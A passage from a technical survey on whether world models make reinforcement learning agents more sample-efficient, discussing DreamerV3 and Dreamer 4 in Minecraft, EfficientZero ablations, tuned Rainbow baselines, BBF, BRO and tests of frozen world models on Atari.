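L_dyn = max(1, KL[ stop(q) ‖ p ])

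L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ stop(p) ])

The first, the prediction loss, penalises wrong predictions of the observation, the reward r and the continuation flag c. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. "Stop" again means training treats that side as fixed. L_dyn therefore moves the predictor's output towards the encoder's codes, and L_rep moves the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. L_rep has a tenth of the weight, because too much pressure towards predictability would make the encoder discard details that matter.

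The encoder could make its codes trivial to predict by putting no information in them. The "max(1, …)", a technique called *free bits*, guards against this. Once the KL divergence between the two distributions falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), both KL losses become constant and training concentrates on the prediction loss.

### Practice in imagination

To train the actor, DreamerV3 computes h and z for a stored moment, and the actor and world model continue from there. At each step, the actor picks an action, the memory updates, the dynamics predictor supplies the next codes, and the reward network supplies the reward. The model doesn't need to generate images. Hafner and colleagues describe these rollouts as 16 steps long but list 15 in their settings, presumably because the first figure includes the starting state. In Minecraft, where the agent acts 20 times a second, a rollout covers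 less than a second of play.

The critic has to account for everything after that. The return for each imagined step is

R_t = r_t + γ · c_t · [ (1 − λ) · v_t + λ · R_(t+1) ], with R_T = v_T

where v is the critic's estimate, γ is 0.997 and λ is 0.95. Each return is thus mostly imagined reward plus the return from the next step on, with a small share of the critic's own estimate mixed in, and the last one is the critic's estimate alone. The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor raises the probability of actions that did better than the critic expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It also gets a small bonus for keeping its choices random, and this is how DreamerV3 explores.

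### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

Reinforcement learning agents usually need retuning for each new kind of task, partly because rewards differ so much in size. Among Atari games, a point in Pong is worth 1, while good scores in some other games reach hundreds of thousands. A learning rate that works for one game can make training fail on another.

DreamerV3 handles large numbers with a function that Hafner and colleagues call symlog:

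symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog function leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged and compresses large ones, so 1 becomes 0.69, 1,000 becomes 6.9 and 100,000 becomes 11.5. Unlike a plain logarithm, it also works on negative numbers. DreamerV3 applies it to observations given as lists of numbers, such as inventory contents.

For rewards and returns, the networks output probabilities over fixed values, called bins, whose spacing grows exponentially out to about ±485 million. The training target is *twohot*, meaning it puts weight only on the two bins on either side of the true number. With neighbouring bins at 2 and 6, a reward of 3 becomes 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second, which gives a weighted average of 3. The loss depends on the probabilities and not on the bins' values, so a huge reward does not cause a huge update.

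The third device scales the actor's returns. DreamerV3 divides them by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but only when that distance exceeds 1. This keeps the bonus for random choices in proportion to the returns, whatever the game's scoring. The threshold matters when rewards are rare. Early in a Minecraft run, nearly all returns are close to zero, and scaling them up would amplify noise until it outweighed the bonus.

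DreamerV3's "one configuration" varies somewhat between benchmarks. The learning rate, loss weights and rollout length are the same everywhere, but the network has 200 million parameters on most benchmarks and 12 million on the two sets of control tasks, where Hafner and colleagues found the smaller one just as good. The replay ratio, the number of replayed steps per collected step, varies much more, from 32 to 1,024, to fit each benchmark's budget. Still, this is far less tuning than most rivals had. In heise's *Study*, Georg Martius of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who was not involved, singled out the use of the same settings for every problem.

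The sample efficiency results are mixed across these benchmarks. On DMLab, a set of 30 tasks in 3D mazes and rooms, DreamerV3 reached 71.4% of the human score after 100 million steps, with each task capped at 100%. IMPALA, a model-free agent, reached 31.0% after the same number of steps and 66.3% after a billion. DreamerV3 therefore scored higher with a tenth of the data, although IMPALA was not designed to save data. On Atari 100k, DreamerV3 had a mean human-normalised score of 1.25 and a median of 0.49, well below EfficientZero on both measures. It scored 1,062 points in Asterix, about a 24th of EfficientZero's score, and zero in Freeway. Some of the gap comes from the test conditions, since EfficientZero's training ended episodes at a lost life and reset games early, but part of it may be because DreamerV3 was not tuned to Atari.

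### The diamond task

A Minecraft player starts with no items in a randomly generated world of one-metre blocks. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, and mining one requires a series of tools. The player turns logs from trees into planks, makes sticks and a crafting table from some of the planks, and uses the table to make a wooden pickaxe from planks and sticks. The wooden pickaxe can mine cobblestone, which is used to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the furnace smelts into ingots. Ingots and sticks make an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. The MineRL competitions of 2019 to 2021 made obtaining a diamond a standard challenge and supplied recordings of skilled human players to learn from.

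In DreamerV3's version, the agent gets one point the first time in an episode that it obtains each of the 12 items. It also loses 0.01 points for each heart of health lost and gains 0.01 for each one restored. An episode ends when the player dies or after 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes. Each episode starts in a new world, so the agent can't memorise where anything is.

The 12 points matter more than the phrase "sparse rewards" suggests. With γ at 0.997, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of a reward now. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to reach a diamond, and a single reward at that distance would be worth about 10⁻³¹ at the start, which is too little for any agent to learn from. The intermediate points keep the next reward close enough to affect learning. Once the agent can reliably make a stone pickaxe, it spends the rest of each episode making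 random mistakes near iron ore, and some of them earn the next point.

Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier to control, in ways that bear on any comparison with humans:

- The agent crafts with a single abstract action, where a human opens a menu and drags items into place.
- It receives exact counts of more than 400 kinds of item, its health and hunger, and a list of the most it has held of each item so far, along with a picture of only 64 by 64 pixels.
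- They changed how blocks break, following an earlier project, because a player normally has to hold a button down.
- One press of the jump key lasts 200 milliseconds, since a single step is too short to trigger a jump.
- Breaking diamond ore no longer ends the episode. In the original software it did, and many successful episodes ended before the agent could pick up the diamond.

The change to block breaking removes an obstacle for an agent that draws each action at random from its policy. If a block takes three seconds to break, the agent must choose "attack" for 60 steps in a row, and a policy that chooses it 90% of the time would do that about once in 550 tries. Humans don't have this problem, so the change mostly removes an artefact of acting 20 times a second, whereas the abstract crafting removes part of the task itself.

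### Every run, but few episodes

Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents that differed only in random seed, each for 100 million environment steps. All ten found at least one diamond. None of the three baselines did, although several of their runs got as far as the iron pickaxe. The average episode return at the end of training was 9.1 for DreamerV3, 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard model-free algorithm. Hafner and colleagues tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for this task and left DreamerV3 at its defaults.

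All ten DreamerV3 training runs obtained at least one diamond, but at the end of training the agent found a diamond in only 0.4% of its episodes, or one in 250. Episodes last up to half an hour, so that is an average of up to 125 hours of play per diamond. In a typical episode, the agent obtained about nine of the 12 items in the chain.

The experiment shows that an agent can discover this chain without demonstrations or a training schedule designed for the game, provided that each link earns a reward. It is weaker evidence that DreamerV3 explores well in general. In BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tests, DreamerV3 scored 0.01 out of 1 in the exploration category, while a version of DQN designed for exploration scored 0.68. DreamerV3 scored exactly zero on Deep Sea, where the only large reward comes after a long series of correct moves, with no sign along the way that they are correct.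 A Minecraft task that rewarded only the diamond would be much more like Deep Sea.

### Hours of play

At the 20 steps a second that Hafner and colleagues report, DreamerV3's 100 million steps come to 5 million seconds, which is 1,389 hours or 58 days of continuous play. Their own figure of about 100 days of in-game time doesn't fit that rate. The Dreamer 4 paper, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), lists about 1,400 hours for DreamerV3. In Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, Hafner gave a figure of nine days of continuous play. That matches the 8.9 days each run took on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, during which the agent played 64 copies of the game at once.

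Over those 8.9 days the agent made about 3.1 million learning updates, one for every 32 steps of play. It replayed each real step about 32 times, roughly a tenth as often as EfficientZero. If every replayed step started a 15-step rollout, DreamerV3 trained on 480 imagined steps for each real one. Even so, it needed several hundred times as much real play as the Atari 100k budget.

There is little data on how long humans take to do the same task. Scientific American reports that experienced players find a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes and that novices take longer, but gives no number for novices. The experienced players' times can't be compared directly with DreamerV3's 1,389 hours, because they leave out the hours those players had already spent on the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) gives a better bound, citing a median of 45 hours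 to finish the game's main story from HowLongToBeat, a site where players record their times. Finishing means killing the Ender Dragon, which normally comes long after the first diamond. Even a player who took all 45 hours to find a diamond would have used about a thirtieth of DreamerV3's playing time, and would afterwards succeed more often than once in 250 attempts. These players may have played similar games or read a guide. Even so, the Minecraft result can't support the premise that agents now match humans in how much data they need.

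### Agents that learned from human play

DreamerV3 seems to need few resources compared with earlier Minecraft agents. A 2021 system by Kanitscheider and colleagues relied on a curriculum that kept adjusting which items to practise as the agent improved. For VPT (Video PreTraining), released in 2022, OpenAI paid contractors to play for about 2,500 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse, and used the recordings to train a network that infers a player's actions from video. That network labelled 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web, and VPT learned to imitate them. VPT did not reach diamonds through imitation alone, but it found them and made diamond pickaxes after a further 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning in the real game, which used 720 graphics processors for nine days.

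DreamerV3 used less than 1% of VPT's playing time, no human data, and one processor instead of 720. But VPT played with a keyboard and mouse and made its tools in the game's own menus, which takes far more precise actions than DreamerV3's single "craft" command. No experiment has tested DreamerV3 with that interface and the same budget, so we don't know how much of the saving would remain.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

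Unlike DreamerV3, which interacted extensively with the game, Dreamer 4 learns only from the contractors' recordings and doesn't play Minecraft until the test. This approach is relevant to robotics because a half-trained robot can break things, so its developers may prefer to train it on recordings first. Dreamer 4 also uses the harder interface, with keyboard, mouse, menus and 640 by 360 pixel images.

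The recordings total 2,541 hours, of which Hafner and colleagues kept 10% for evaluation. At 20 frames a second, the full set has 183 million frames. That is more experience than DreamerV3's 100 million steps, so Dreamer 4 is not more sample-efficient in that sense. Its advance is that it can learn from recordings.

Training has three phases. In the first, a network of 400 million parameters learns to compress each frame, and a second network of 1.6 billion learns to predict the next compressed frame from the previous ones and the actions. The second network works by removing noise. It sees a mixture

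x_τ = (1 − τ) · x₀ + τ · x₁

where x₀ is pure noise, x₁ is the real compressed frame and τ runs from 0 to 1, and it learns to recover x₁. To imagine a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in several passes. The standard recipe takes 64 passes, which gave less than one frame a second on one Nvidia H100 processor. Dreamer 4's network also receives the size of the step it should take, and it learns to make one big step match two half-sized ones. It then needs only four passes. With other changes to the network, it generates about 21 frames a second, slightly faster than Minecraft itself runs.

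In the second phase, the network learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Each training clip has one of 20 task labels, such as "mine iron ore", which Hafner and colleagues derived from the events logged in the recordings. The agent can then be given a label and carry out that task.

Reinforcement learning comes only in the third phase. Rollouts start from recorded moments, and the world model, now frozen, supplies everything that follows. The policy loss is

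L = (1 − α)/|D⁻| · Σ_(D⁻) ln π(a|s) − α/|D⁺| · Σ_(D⁺) ln π(a|s) + (β/N) · Σ KL[ π ‖ π_prior ]

D⁺ holds the imagined states whose return was at least as high as expected, D⁻ holds those whose return was lower, and N is the total number of states in both groups. With α at 0.5 the two groups count equally, so the sizes of the rewards no longer matter. The last term, with β at 0.3, pulls the policy back towards the imitation policy to keep the agent out of situations that no contractor recorded, where the world model's predictions would be unreliable.

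Hafner and colleagues tested the resulting agent on 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes in new worlds. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained each item. Except for VPT and Gemma 3, the agents learned from the contractor recordings alone. Gemma 3 learned from the same recordings after Google's general pretraining on images and text.

| Item | Dreamer 4 | Imitation, starting from the world model | Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | Imitation from scratch | VPT, imitation only |
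|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
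| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes. That rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.4%, but no other agent in the test found any. The rate can't be compared with DreamerV3's 0.4% because almost everything about the two tests differs.

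The iron pickaxe is more informative, because it is hard and the counts are large. Starting the imitation from the world model instead of from scratch raised the success rate from 0.6% to 16.9%. Practice in imagination then raised it to 29.0% and cut the average time to obtain the pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Most of the gain over plain imitation therefore came from learning to predict video, and a smaller but clear part came from practice in imagination, which made no difference on the easy items. Predictive training also beat Gemma 3, which had been trained on far more data of other kinds.

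Hafner and colleagues stress that Dreamer 4 beat VPT with a hundredth of the data, but the comparison is less favourable to world models than this suggests. They also trained a simple imitation agent from scratch on the contractor recordings, without task labels, which is the fairest match for VPT. This agent made a crafting table in 63.8% of episodes, compared with 4.7% for VPT. Much of the hundredfold saving therefore came from using real recorded actions, and perhaps better imitation methods, rather than from the world model.

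Dreamer 4 also relied heavily on task labels. During the test, the agent follows a fixed list of 25 sub-tasks, written by Hafner and colleagues, that begins with collecting ten logs and ends with mining diamonds. When they removed the labels from the agent that imitates from the world model, its success rate for the iron pickaxe fell from 16.9% to 0.1%. Dreamer 4 learned from pixels how to carry out each step, which is difficult, but people supplied the order of the steps. DreamerV3 had to find that order through its rewards.

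Dreamer 4's world model simulates Minecraft well over short stretches. When a human player tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, 14 worked. Only five worked in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to fill in large structures that the player had not built. But Dreamer 4's model has a context of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes blur or change. A 20-minute chain of tools is hard to simulate with such a short context, which may be one reason why success falls so steeply after the stone pickaxe.

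The most encouraging result for saving data is that the world model can learn from video that mostly lacks recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all the video but gave them the matching key presses for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions instead of 2,541, the model got 85% of the benefit of full action data on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. Ordinary video, which is plentiful, could therefore supply most of what such a model needs. They measured only the accuracy of predicted frames, so it remains untested whether the result carries over to success at the diamond task.

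None of this made computation cheaper. Dreamer 4 trained on between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU-v5p chips, compared with DreamerV3's one graphics processor.

### The dragon

When *Nature* published DreamerV3, Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who had worked on VPT, told Scientific American that the ultimate challenge in Minecraft was killing the Ender Dragon. Eighteen months later, AI agents did it without a learned world model of the game. Faldor and colleagues put four copies of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model, into one new world. Within two hours the agents had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether, an underworld with materials needed to reach the dragon. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times. Faldor and colleagues estimate that the run cost about $520 at list prices.

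The agents wrote 2,783 short programs for Mineflayer, a library that lets code control a Minecraft player, and read the text it returned instead of seeing pixels and pressing keys. A program can look up all the iron ore within 16 blocks, whereas DreamerV3 had to dig its way to ore and recognise it in a tiny image. Voyager, a 2023 agent, had already used a language model this way and got about as far along the chain of tools as DreamerV3. The Argon run was also a single attempt, on Easy difficulty, by a team of four.

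Even with those allowances, the result is awkward for the argument from sample efficiency. The four players got diamonds within two hours, so they played for at most eight hours in total, compared with 1,389 for DreamerV3. The instructions contained no game strategy, and Faldor and colleagues found no sign that the agents had looked anything up on the web. The agents presumably knew about pickaxes, portals and dragons from the text they were pretrained on. So an agent can need very little practice in a game because it has already used a vast amount of data and computation elsewhere, which is the opposite of what the case for algorithmic headroom requires.

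## Controlled experiments on where the gains come from

The case for headroom assumes that agents such as EfficientZero are sample-efficient because they learn a world model. Some controlled experiments test this by removing a part from a model-based agent. Others give a model-free agent the same number of updates or a bigger network and measure how much of the gap in sample efficiency remains.

### Removing parts of EfficientZero

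Ye and colleagues retrained EfficientZero on all 26 Atari 100k games, removing one of its three additions to MuZero each time. The additions are a consistency loss on predicted states, a value prefix (a predicted sum of rewards), and an off-policy correction for data from earlier play. The last column of the table is a count based on their scores for the individual games.

| Version | Mean | Median | Games above the human reference |
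|---|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 | 14 |
| Without off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 | 12 |
| Without value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 | 10 |
| Without consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 | 4 |
| MuZero baseline, with none of the three | 0.562 | 0.227 | 5 |

The consistency loss matters most by a wide margin. Without it, EfficientZero's median score falls below the 0.415 scored by SPR, a model-free agent, even though EfficientZero still searches before every move.

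The three drops in the mean add up to 1.99, but the total gain over the MuZero baseline is 1.38, so the effects of the components must depend on one another. Without the consistency loss, the value prefix and the correction together add 0.32 to the mean, but when the loss is present, removing either one lowers the mean by about 0.46. This is probably because both rely on the model. The value prefix is computed from a series of imagined states, and the correction starts a new search from an old position, so neither helps much if the imagined states are wrong.

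Ye and colleagues also froze the trained networks and trained a decoder to reconstruct screens from their hidden states. States computed from real screens decoded well with or without the consistency loss, but states predicted by the model decoded into recognisable screens only when it had been trained with that loss. So in two hours of play, MuZero's own training signals hadn't taught the model to predict what comes next, at least in a form that the decoder could read.

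Ye and colleagues used Pong to test why the value prefix helps. They recorded 100,000 steps from a half-trained agent and trained two predictors on part of the data, one to predict each reward separately and one to predict the value prefix. The reward predictor had the lower training error, but the value prefix predictor did much better on held-out play five steps ahead. The reward predictor had overfitted to exactly when points were scored.

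Ye and colleagues tested the two parts of the off-policy correction by removing each separately on eight games. The first part uses fewer real rewards from older trajectories, and the second takes the rest of the value estimate from a new search. In Q\*bert, the score fell from 15,269 to 7,945 without the first part and only to 14,738 without the second. Up'n Down showed the same pattern. Pong and Seaquest lost points without the second part, but across the eight games the first part contributed more, and it is simpler and can also be used by a model-free agent.

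Like SPR, which has a similar loss, EfficientZero combines its consistency loss with *data augmentation*, which means training on slightly shifted or brightened copies of the screens. The gain could therefore come from the augmentation. In another test on eight games, the Breakout score fell from 389 points to 365 without augmentation and to 12 without the consistency loss, so the gain came mostly from learning to predict.

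These scores are noisy for any single game. EfficientZero did slightly better on Alien without the consistency loss, and its Breakout score without that loss was 237 in the 26-game ablation but 12 in the eight-game test. A larger problem is that none of these ablations removes the search, which EfficientZero uses to pick moves, set policy targets and estimate values. A better model could improve all three, but the consistency loss also trains the network that encodes the screen, which would help even an agent that never plans. Model-free controls are needed to separate these two effects.

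### Rainbow with more updates

The first such controls concerned SimPLe, the agent that trained inside a video-prediction model. Its main baseline was Rainbow, which Kaiser and colleagues had tuned for small amounts of data. They tuned it only on Pong and ran each setting for a million steps, ten times the benchmark's limit. They tried one update per step and one per four steps, and chose the second. Their Rainbow therefore learned from its two hours of play about as slowly as the standard version, while SimPLe also trained on millions of imagined steps.

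Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, argued that this difference explained the result. Imagined play can contain no more information than the real play that trained the model, but it allows far more policy updates. Kielak calculated that an agent using DQN inside SimPLe's model would make the equivalent of 31.5 updates per real step, against 0.25 for standard DQN or Rainbow.

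Kielak increased Rainbow's updates to eight per step, shortened its period of random exploration to 50,000 steps, and more frequently refreshed its target network, a delayed copy that supplies the values an agent trains towards. The new version and SimPLe each won 13 of the 26 games. The new version's median human-normalised score was 0.204, compared with 0.102 for SimPLe and 0.023 for the Rainbow that Kaiser and colleagues had tuned. In Freeway, where SimPLe had shown its greatest advantage, the new version scored 25 and SimPLe 16.7. The new version trained in under a day on eight processor cores, while the full version of SimPLe took more than three weeks.

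Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). They compared SimPLe's learned model with the memory of past transitions that Rainbow trains on. Their version of Rainbow made one update per step. It trained on 3.2 million replayed samples, while SimPLe trained on 15.2 million samples from its model, according to *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021).

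A replay memory is already a model in some ways. Given a stored state and the action the agent took there, it returns exactly what happened next. It has no data on actions the agent didn't take, so a learned model should have the advantage for those actions. But the model has to extrapolate from little data in those cases, so its predictions are also the least reliable.

Kielak's evidence shows that much of SimPLe's reported advantage came from a baseline that trained too little, but it doesn't show that SimPLe's model was useless. SimPLe scored 12.8 in Pong and Kielak's Rainbow 1.3, while Rainbow did far better in Kangaroo. The overall ranking depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. With the final scores that Ye and colleagues list, SimPLe leads on the mean, at 0.443 to 0.264, and trails on the median, at 0.144 to 0.204.

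The same weakness affected a claim about Episodic Backward Update, a model-free method that replays whole episodes from end to start. It had beaten standard DQN on 20 of the 25 games that Kielak tested, at 2.5 million steps per game, but it beat a DQN with one update per step on 14. A fair test of any new method, with or without a world model, has to control for the number of updates.

Neither tuned Rainbow came close to human scores, though, and when EfficientZero passed the human average in 2021 no model-free agent could match it.

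### BBF, a model-free agent at human level

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent called BBF. It learns a value for each action, as DQN does, and usually takes the action with the highest value. It doesn't search and doesn't train on imagined rollouts.

BBF starts from SR-SPR, a version of SPR that can make many more updates per step because it periodically resets its network. Resets counter overfitting to early experience by discarding much of what the network has learned while keeping the stored play, so the agent can relearn from better data. BBF makes eight updates per step, or 800,000 in a run, and resets every 40,000 updates. Its resets give the last layers new random weights and move the image-processing layers 50% of the way towards random weights, compared with 20% in SR-SPR.

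The second change is a larger network. BBF uses 15 layers, each four times as wide as usual, while most Atari agents still used the three-layer network from DQN.

Schwarzer and colleagues also varied two quantities after each reset. BBF's value targets start with ten real rewards followed by an estimate, and the number of rewards falls to three over the next 10,000 updates. Long targets spread reward information quickly but leave larger errors at the end, so BBF uses them only while it is relearning. Over the same period, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, so the agent learns first about nearby rewards and then about more distant ones. BBF also uses weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero to limit overfitting.

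| | BBF | EfficientZero |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 1.045 | 1.020 |
| Mean | 2.247 | 1.945 |
| Median | 0.917 | 1.116 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.344 | 0.371 |
| Games above the human reference | 12 | 14 |
| Runs per game | 50 | 3 |

EfficientZero's median here uses the corrected score for Q\*bert. Its averages come from three runs per game, so they are much less certain than BBF's, and the small differences in the table don't establish which agent is better. The results still show that an agent can reach the human average in two hours of play without planning.

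BBF and EfficientZero also reuse their data about equally. BBF makes eight updates of 32 transitions for each step, so it samples each transition about 256 times, compared with about 307 for EfficientZero. More reuse therefore can't explain how BBF keeps up with EfficientZero without planning.

BBF scored higher than EfficientZero in 16 of the 26 games, but there were large gaps in both directions. BBF scored 3,946 to EfficientZero's 25,558 in Asterix, and 4,447 to 14,449 in Q\*bert. It scored 6,615 to EfficientZero's 724 in Kangaroo, and 7,549 to 1,117 in Chopper Command. No single agent had the better of the two scores in every game, so there was still room to improve data efficiency on this benchmark after 2023.

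BBF still learns to predict, however, because it inherits SPR's self-prediction loss. Schwarzer and colleagues found that performance dropped substantially when they removed this loss, and they call its similarity to EfficientZero's a "striking commonality". BBF is therefore a good control for measuring the effect of planning, but a poor one for measuring the effect of learning to predict.

The ablations also cover the other parts, with 15 runs per game. Resets were important, and the stronger resets beat SR-SPR's gentler ones. The changing reward horizon did better than a constant horizon of three or ten, and weight decay helped more at eight updates per step than at two. The slow-moving target network, which earlier agents for this benchmark often left out, became essential once the networks were large.

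Schwarzer and colleagues tuned BBF on the 26 benchmark games, so its gains might have been specific to those games. To check, they repeated the ablations on 29 other Atari games that they hadn't used in the design. These games were harder for both BBF and DQN, but BBF's components generally helped even more there. BBF also performed well with sticky actions, so it doesn't depend on memorising a fixed sequence of moves.

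### Network size and replay ratio

More computation alone does not seem to explain BBF's gains. Schwarzer and colleagues widened the networks of SPR, SR-SPR and BBF at two updates per step. SR-SPR was best at one or two times the normal width and got worse beyond that, while BBF kept improving up to four times the width and did about as well at eight. In both SR-SPR and BBF, the 15-layer network beat the old three-layer one at every width, even though the old one has about 50% more parameters.

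The larger networks fitted their training targets better in both agents, but this raised scores only in BBF. A larger network therefore helps once the rest of the method can use it. Raising the replay ratio, the number of updates per step, however, improved both agents, and BBF stayed about 0.45 ahead on the interquartile mean at every ratio.

*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* reports a much larger set of experiments in simulated robot control, with more than 15,000 training runs. The resulting agent, BRO, is model-free and receives direct measurements such as joint positions rather than images. The experiments tested every combination of five replay ratios and five sizes of the *critic*, the network that estimates values. Critic size had a much stronger effect than replay ratio, though the benefit of a larger critic levelled off at about 5 million parameters.

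As with BBF, the method had to change first. BRO's critic normalises the signals in every layer to keep their size stable. On the hardest tasks, which involve a simulated dog, BRO's average return was 764 with this critic and 167 with a plain network. The plain network's prediction errors grew to about 60 million, compared with 0.38 for the normalised critic. Putting the new critic into a standard agent without BRO's other changes also gave weak results.

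The BRO experiments compared BRO, a model-free agent, with TD-MPC2, the leading model-based agent for such tasks. On seven of the hardest tasks, TD-MPC2 eventually reached BRO's level but needed about 2.5 times as many steps. This is evidence against the idea that agents with world models must need less data. However, these tasks give the agent exact measurements, and a world model might help more when the agent has to work from images.

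In the BRO experiments, several refinements, such as more optimistic exploration, improved agents with critics of 1 million and 5 million parameters but not those with 26 million. At that size, extra computation had replaced better methods, whereas the headroom argument predicts that better methods can replace computation.

### Training new policies inside frozen world models

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how good the world models are in five agents that learn by practising inside them. None of the experiments above measured this. DreamerV3, STORM and TWISTER predict compact internal states, and the last two use transformers, the type of network behind language models. Simulus predicts a screen as a series of discrete codes. DIAMOND generates the pixels of each new screen by removing noise from an image, as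 image generators do.

Lu and colleagues trained each agent on Atari 100k as usual, with the world model and the policy improving together, and then froze the finished model. They replaced the policy with a new one trained from scratch entirely inside the frozen model, using the agent's own learning procedure. They then tested the new policy in the real game over 20 episodes. Pong scores range from −21, the worst possible, to 21, a perfect game.

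| Agent | Pong, original agent | Pong, new policy from the frozen model | Benchmark games in which the new policy did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | Not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of the 26-game test because it would have taken more than two weeks of computation per game.

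To see what went wrong, they took a policy that another system had learned in real Pong and ran it inside each frozen model. In DreamerV3's model the ball vanished, in DIAMOND's the player's paddle vanished, and in Simulus's the ball reversed direction for no reason. STORM's model failed to respond properly to the player's actions. Each agent's own policy had produced sensible-looking play in the same model, because the policy and model had trained together and the policy had rarely reached situations outside the model's training data.

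Some of the new policies lost far more than others. STORM's frozen models were nearly worthless, and policies trained in them scored exactly zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,800 points. Simulus did much better. Its new policies scored 138 in Breakout, compared with the original agent's 162, and 27,545 in Road Runner, compared with 33,255, but they scored zero in Kangaroo, where the original agent scored 8,220. Some world models can evidently train a decent policy for some games without new data, so counting the games lost makes the frozen models look more alike than they are.

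Part of the problem in Pong is that the ball takes up only a few pixels, so ignoring it adds little to the error of a model trained to reproduce the whole screen. Lu and colleagues added an extra penalty for errors in the region of the ball and trained new world models on a fixed set of 100,000 steps. Policies trained on the images from these models scored between 5.8 and 12 points higher for every agent except STORM, though the best still averaged only −1.0. A better training signal can improve a weak model, but here the researchers had to specify which object was important.

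The study trained each agent only once, and on the full benchmark it also used a single run of the new policy for each comparison. Chance can matter a lot with so few runs. The reproduced DreamerV3 scored about 9,050 in Up'n Down, compared with a published 46,910, and TWISTER scored zero in Freeway instead of 32. A consistent loss over 22 to 26 games is unlikely to be luck, but the size of the loss in any one game may be. None of the five agents plans by search as EfficientZero does. The study also had no model-free control, so it can't show how the original agents would have done without a world model.

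The test is also much harder than the job a world model does in normal training. A policy that starts from scratch passes through every stage from random to skilled play, and it can learn to exploit any error it finds in the model, with no correction from the real game. In normal training, the agent soon plays the real game with its updated policy, and the new data expose the model's errors.

This led Lu and colleagues to suggest that the world model in such an agent works mainly as a "local data augmentor". It produces extra training examples close to what the agent is currently doing, and it does not need to simulate the whole game reliably. On this reading, the agents are more like model-free agents that learn from stored experience than they look, and the model helps mainly by providing more varied training data per real step.

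To test whether the world model has to keep up with the policy, Lu and colleagues froze the model partway through training while the agent kept playing, collecting data and improving its policy. If the model does have to keep up, freezing it should hurt. DreamerV3's Pong score fell from 1.0 to −19 or below regardless of when the model was frozen, and DIAMOND's fell from 20.8 to between 11.4 and 16.2. TWISTER lost less when the model was frozen early than when it was frozen later. Simulus did better with freezing than without it, and STORM's result depended on the timing. Lu and colleagues therefore claim only partial support for their explanation.

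*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) reports a more favourable case, from a game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map. A policy trained only on imagined 1,400-step episodes inside a learned model won 70.2% of 600 real games against the game's built-in opponent, from starting positions not used in training or selection. It did so only when playing as one of the two sides. It won no games as the other side, and the built-in opponent also won none when it played that side.

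Kieto's result also depended on continually correcting the world model. An early version that trained only in the model won no games. Later versions won a third of their games and then collapsed within a few updates, with no warning in the rewards inside the model. On the policy's own games, the model predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as actually fell. Continuously retraining it on those games raised the win rate by 9.2 percentage points with everything else held fixed. The loop played about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy, and Kieto does not claim sample efficiency. The work is a single-author preprint on one game, but it fits the idea that a world model is most useful while fresh experience keeps correcting it.

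### Dividing the credit

Schwarzer and colleagues list scores on the same 26 games for a series of model-free agents, most of which build on the one before. Comparing these scores gives a rough idea of how much each component adds.

| Agent | Main additions | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
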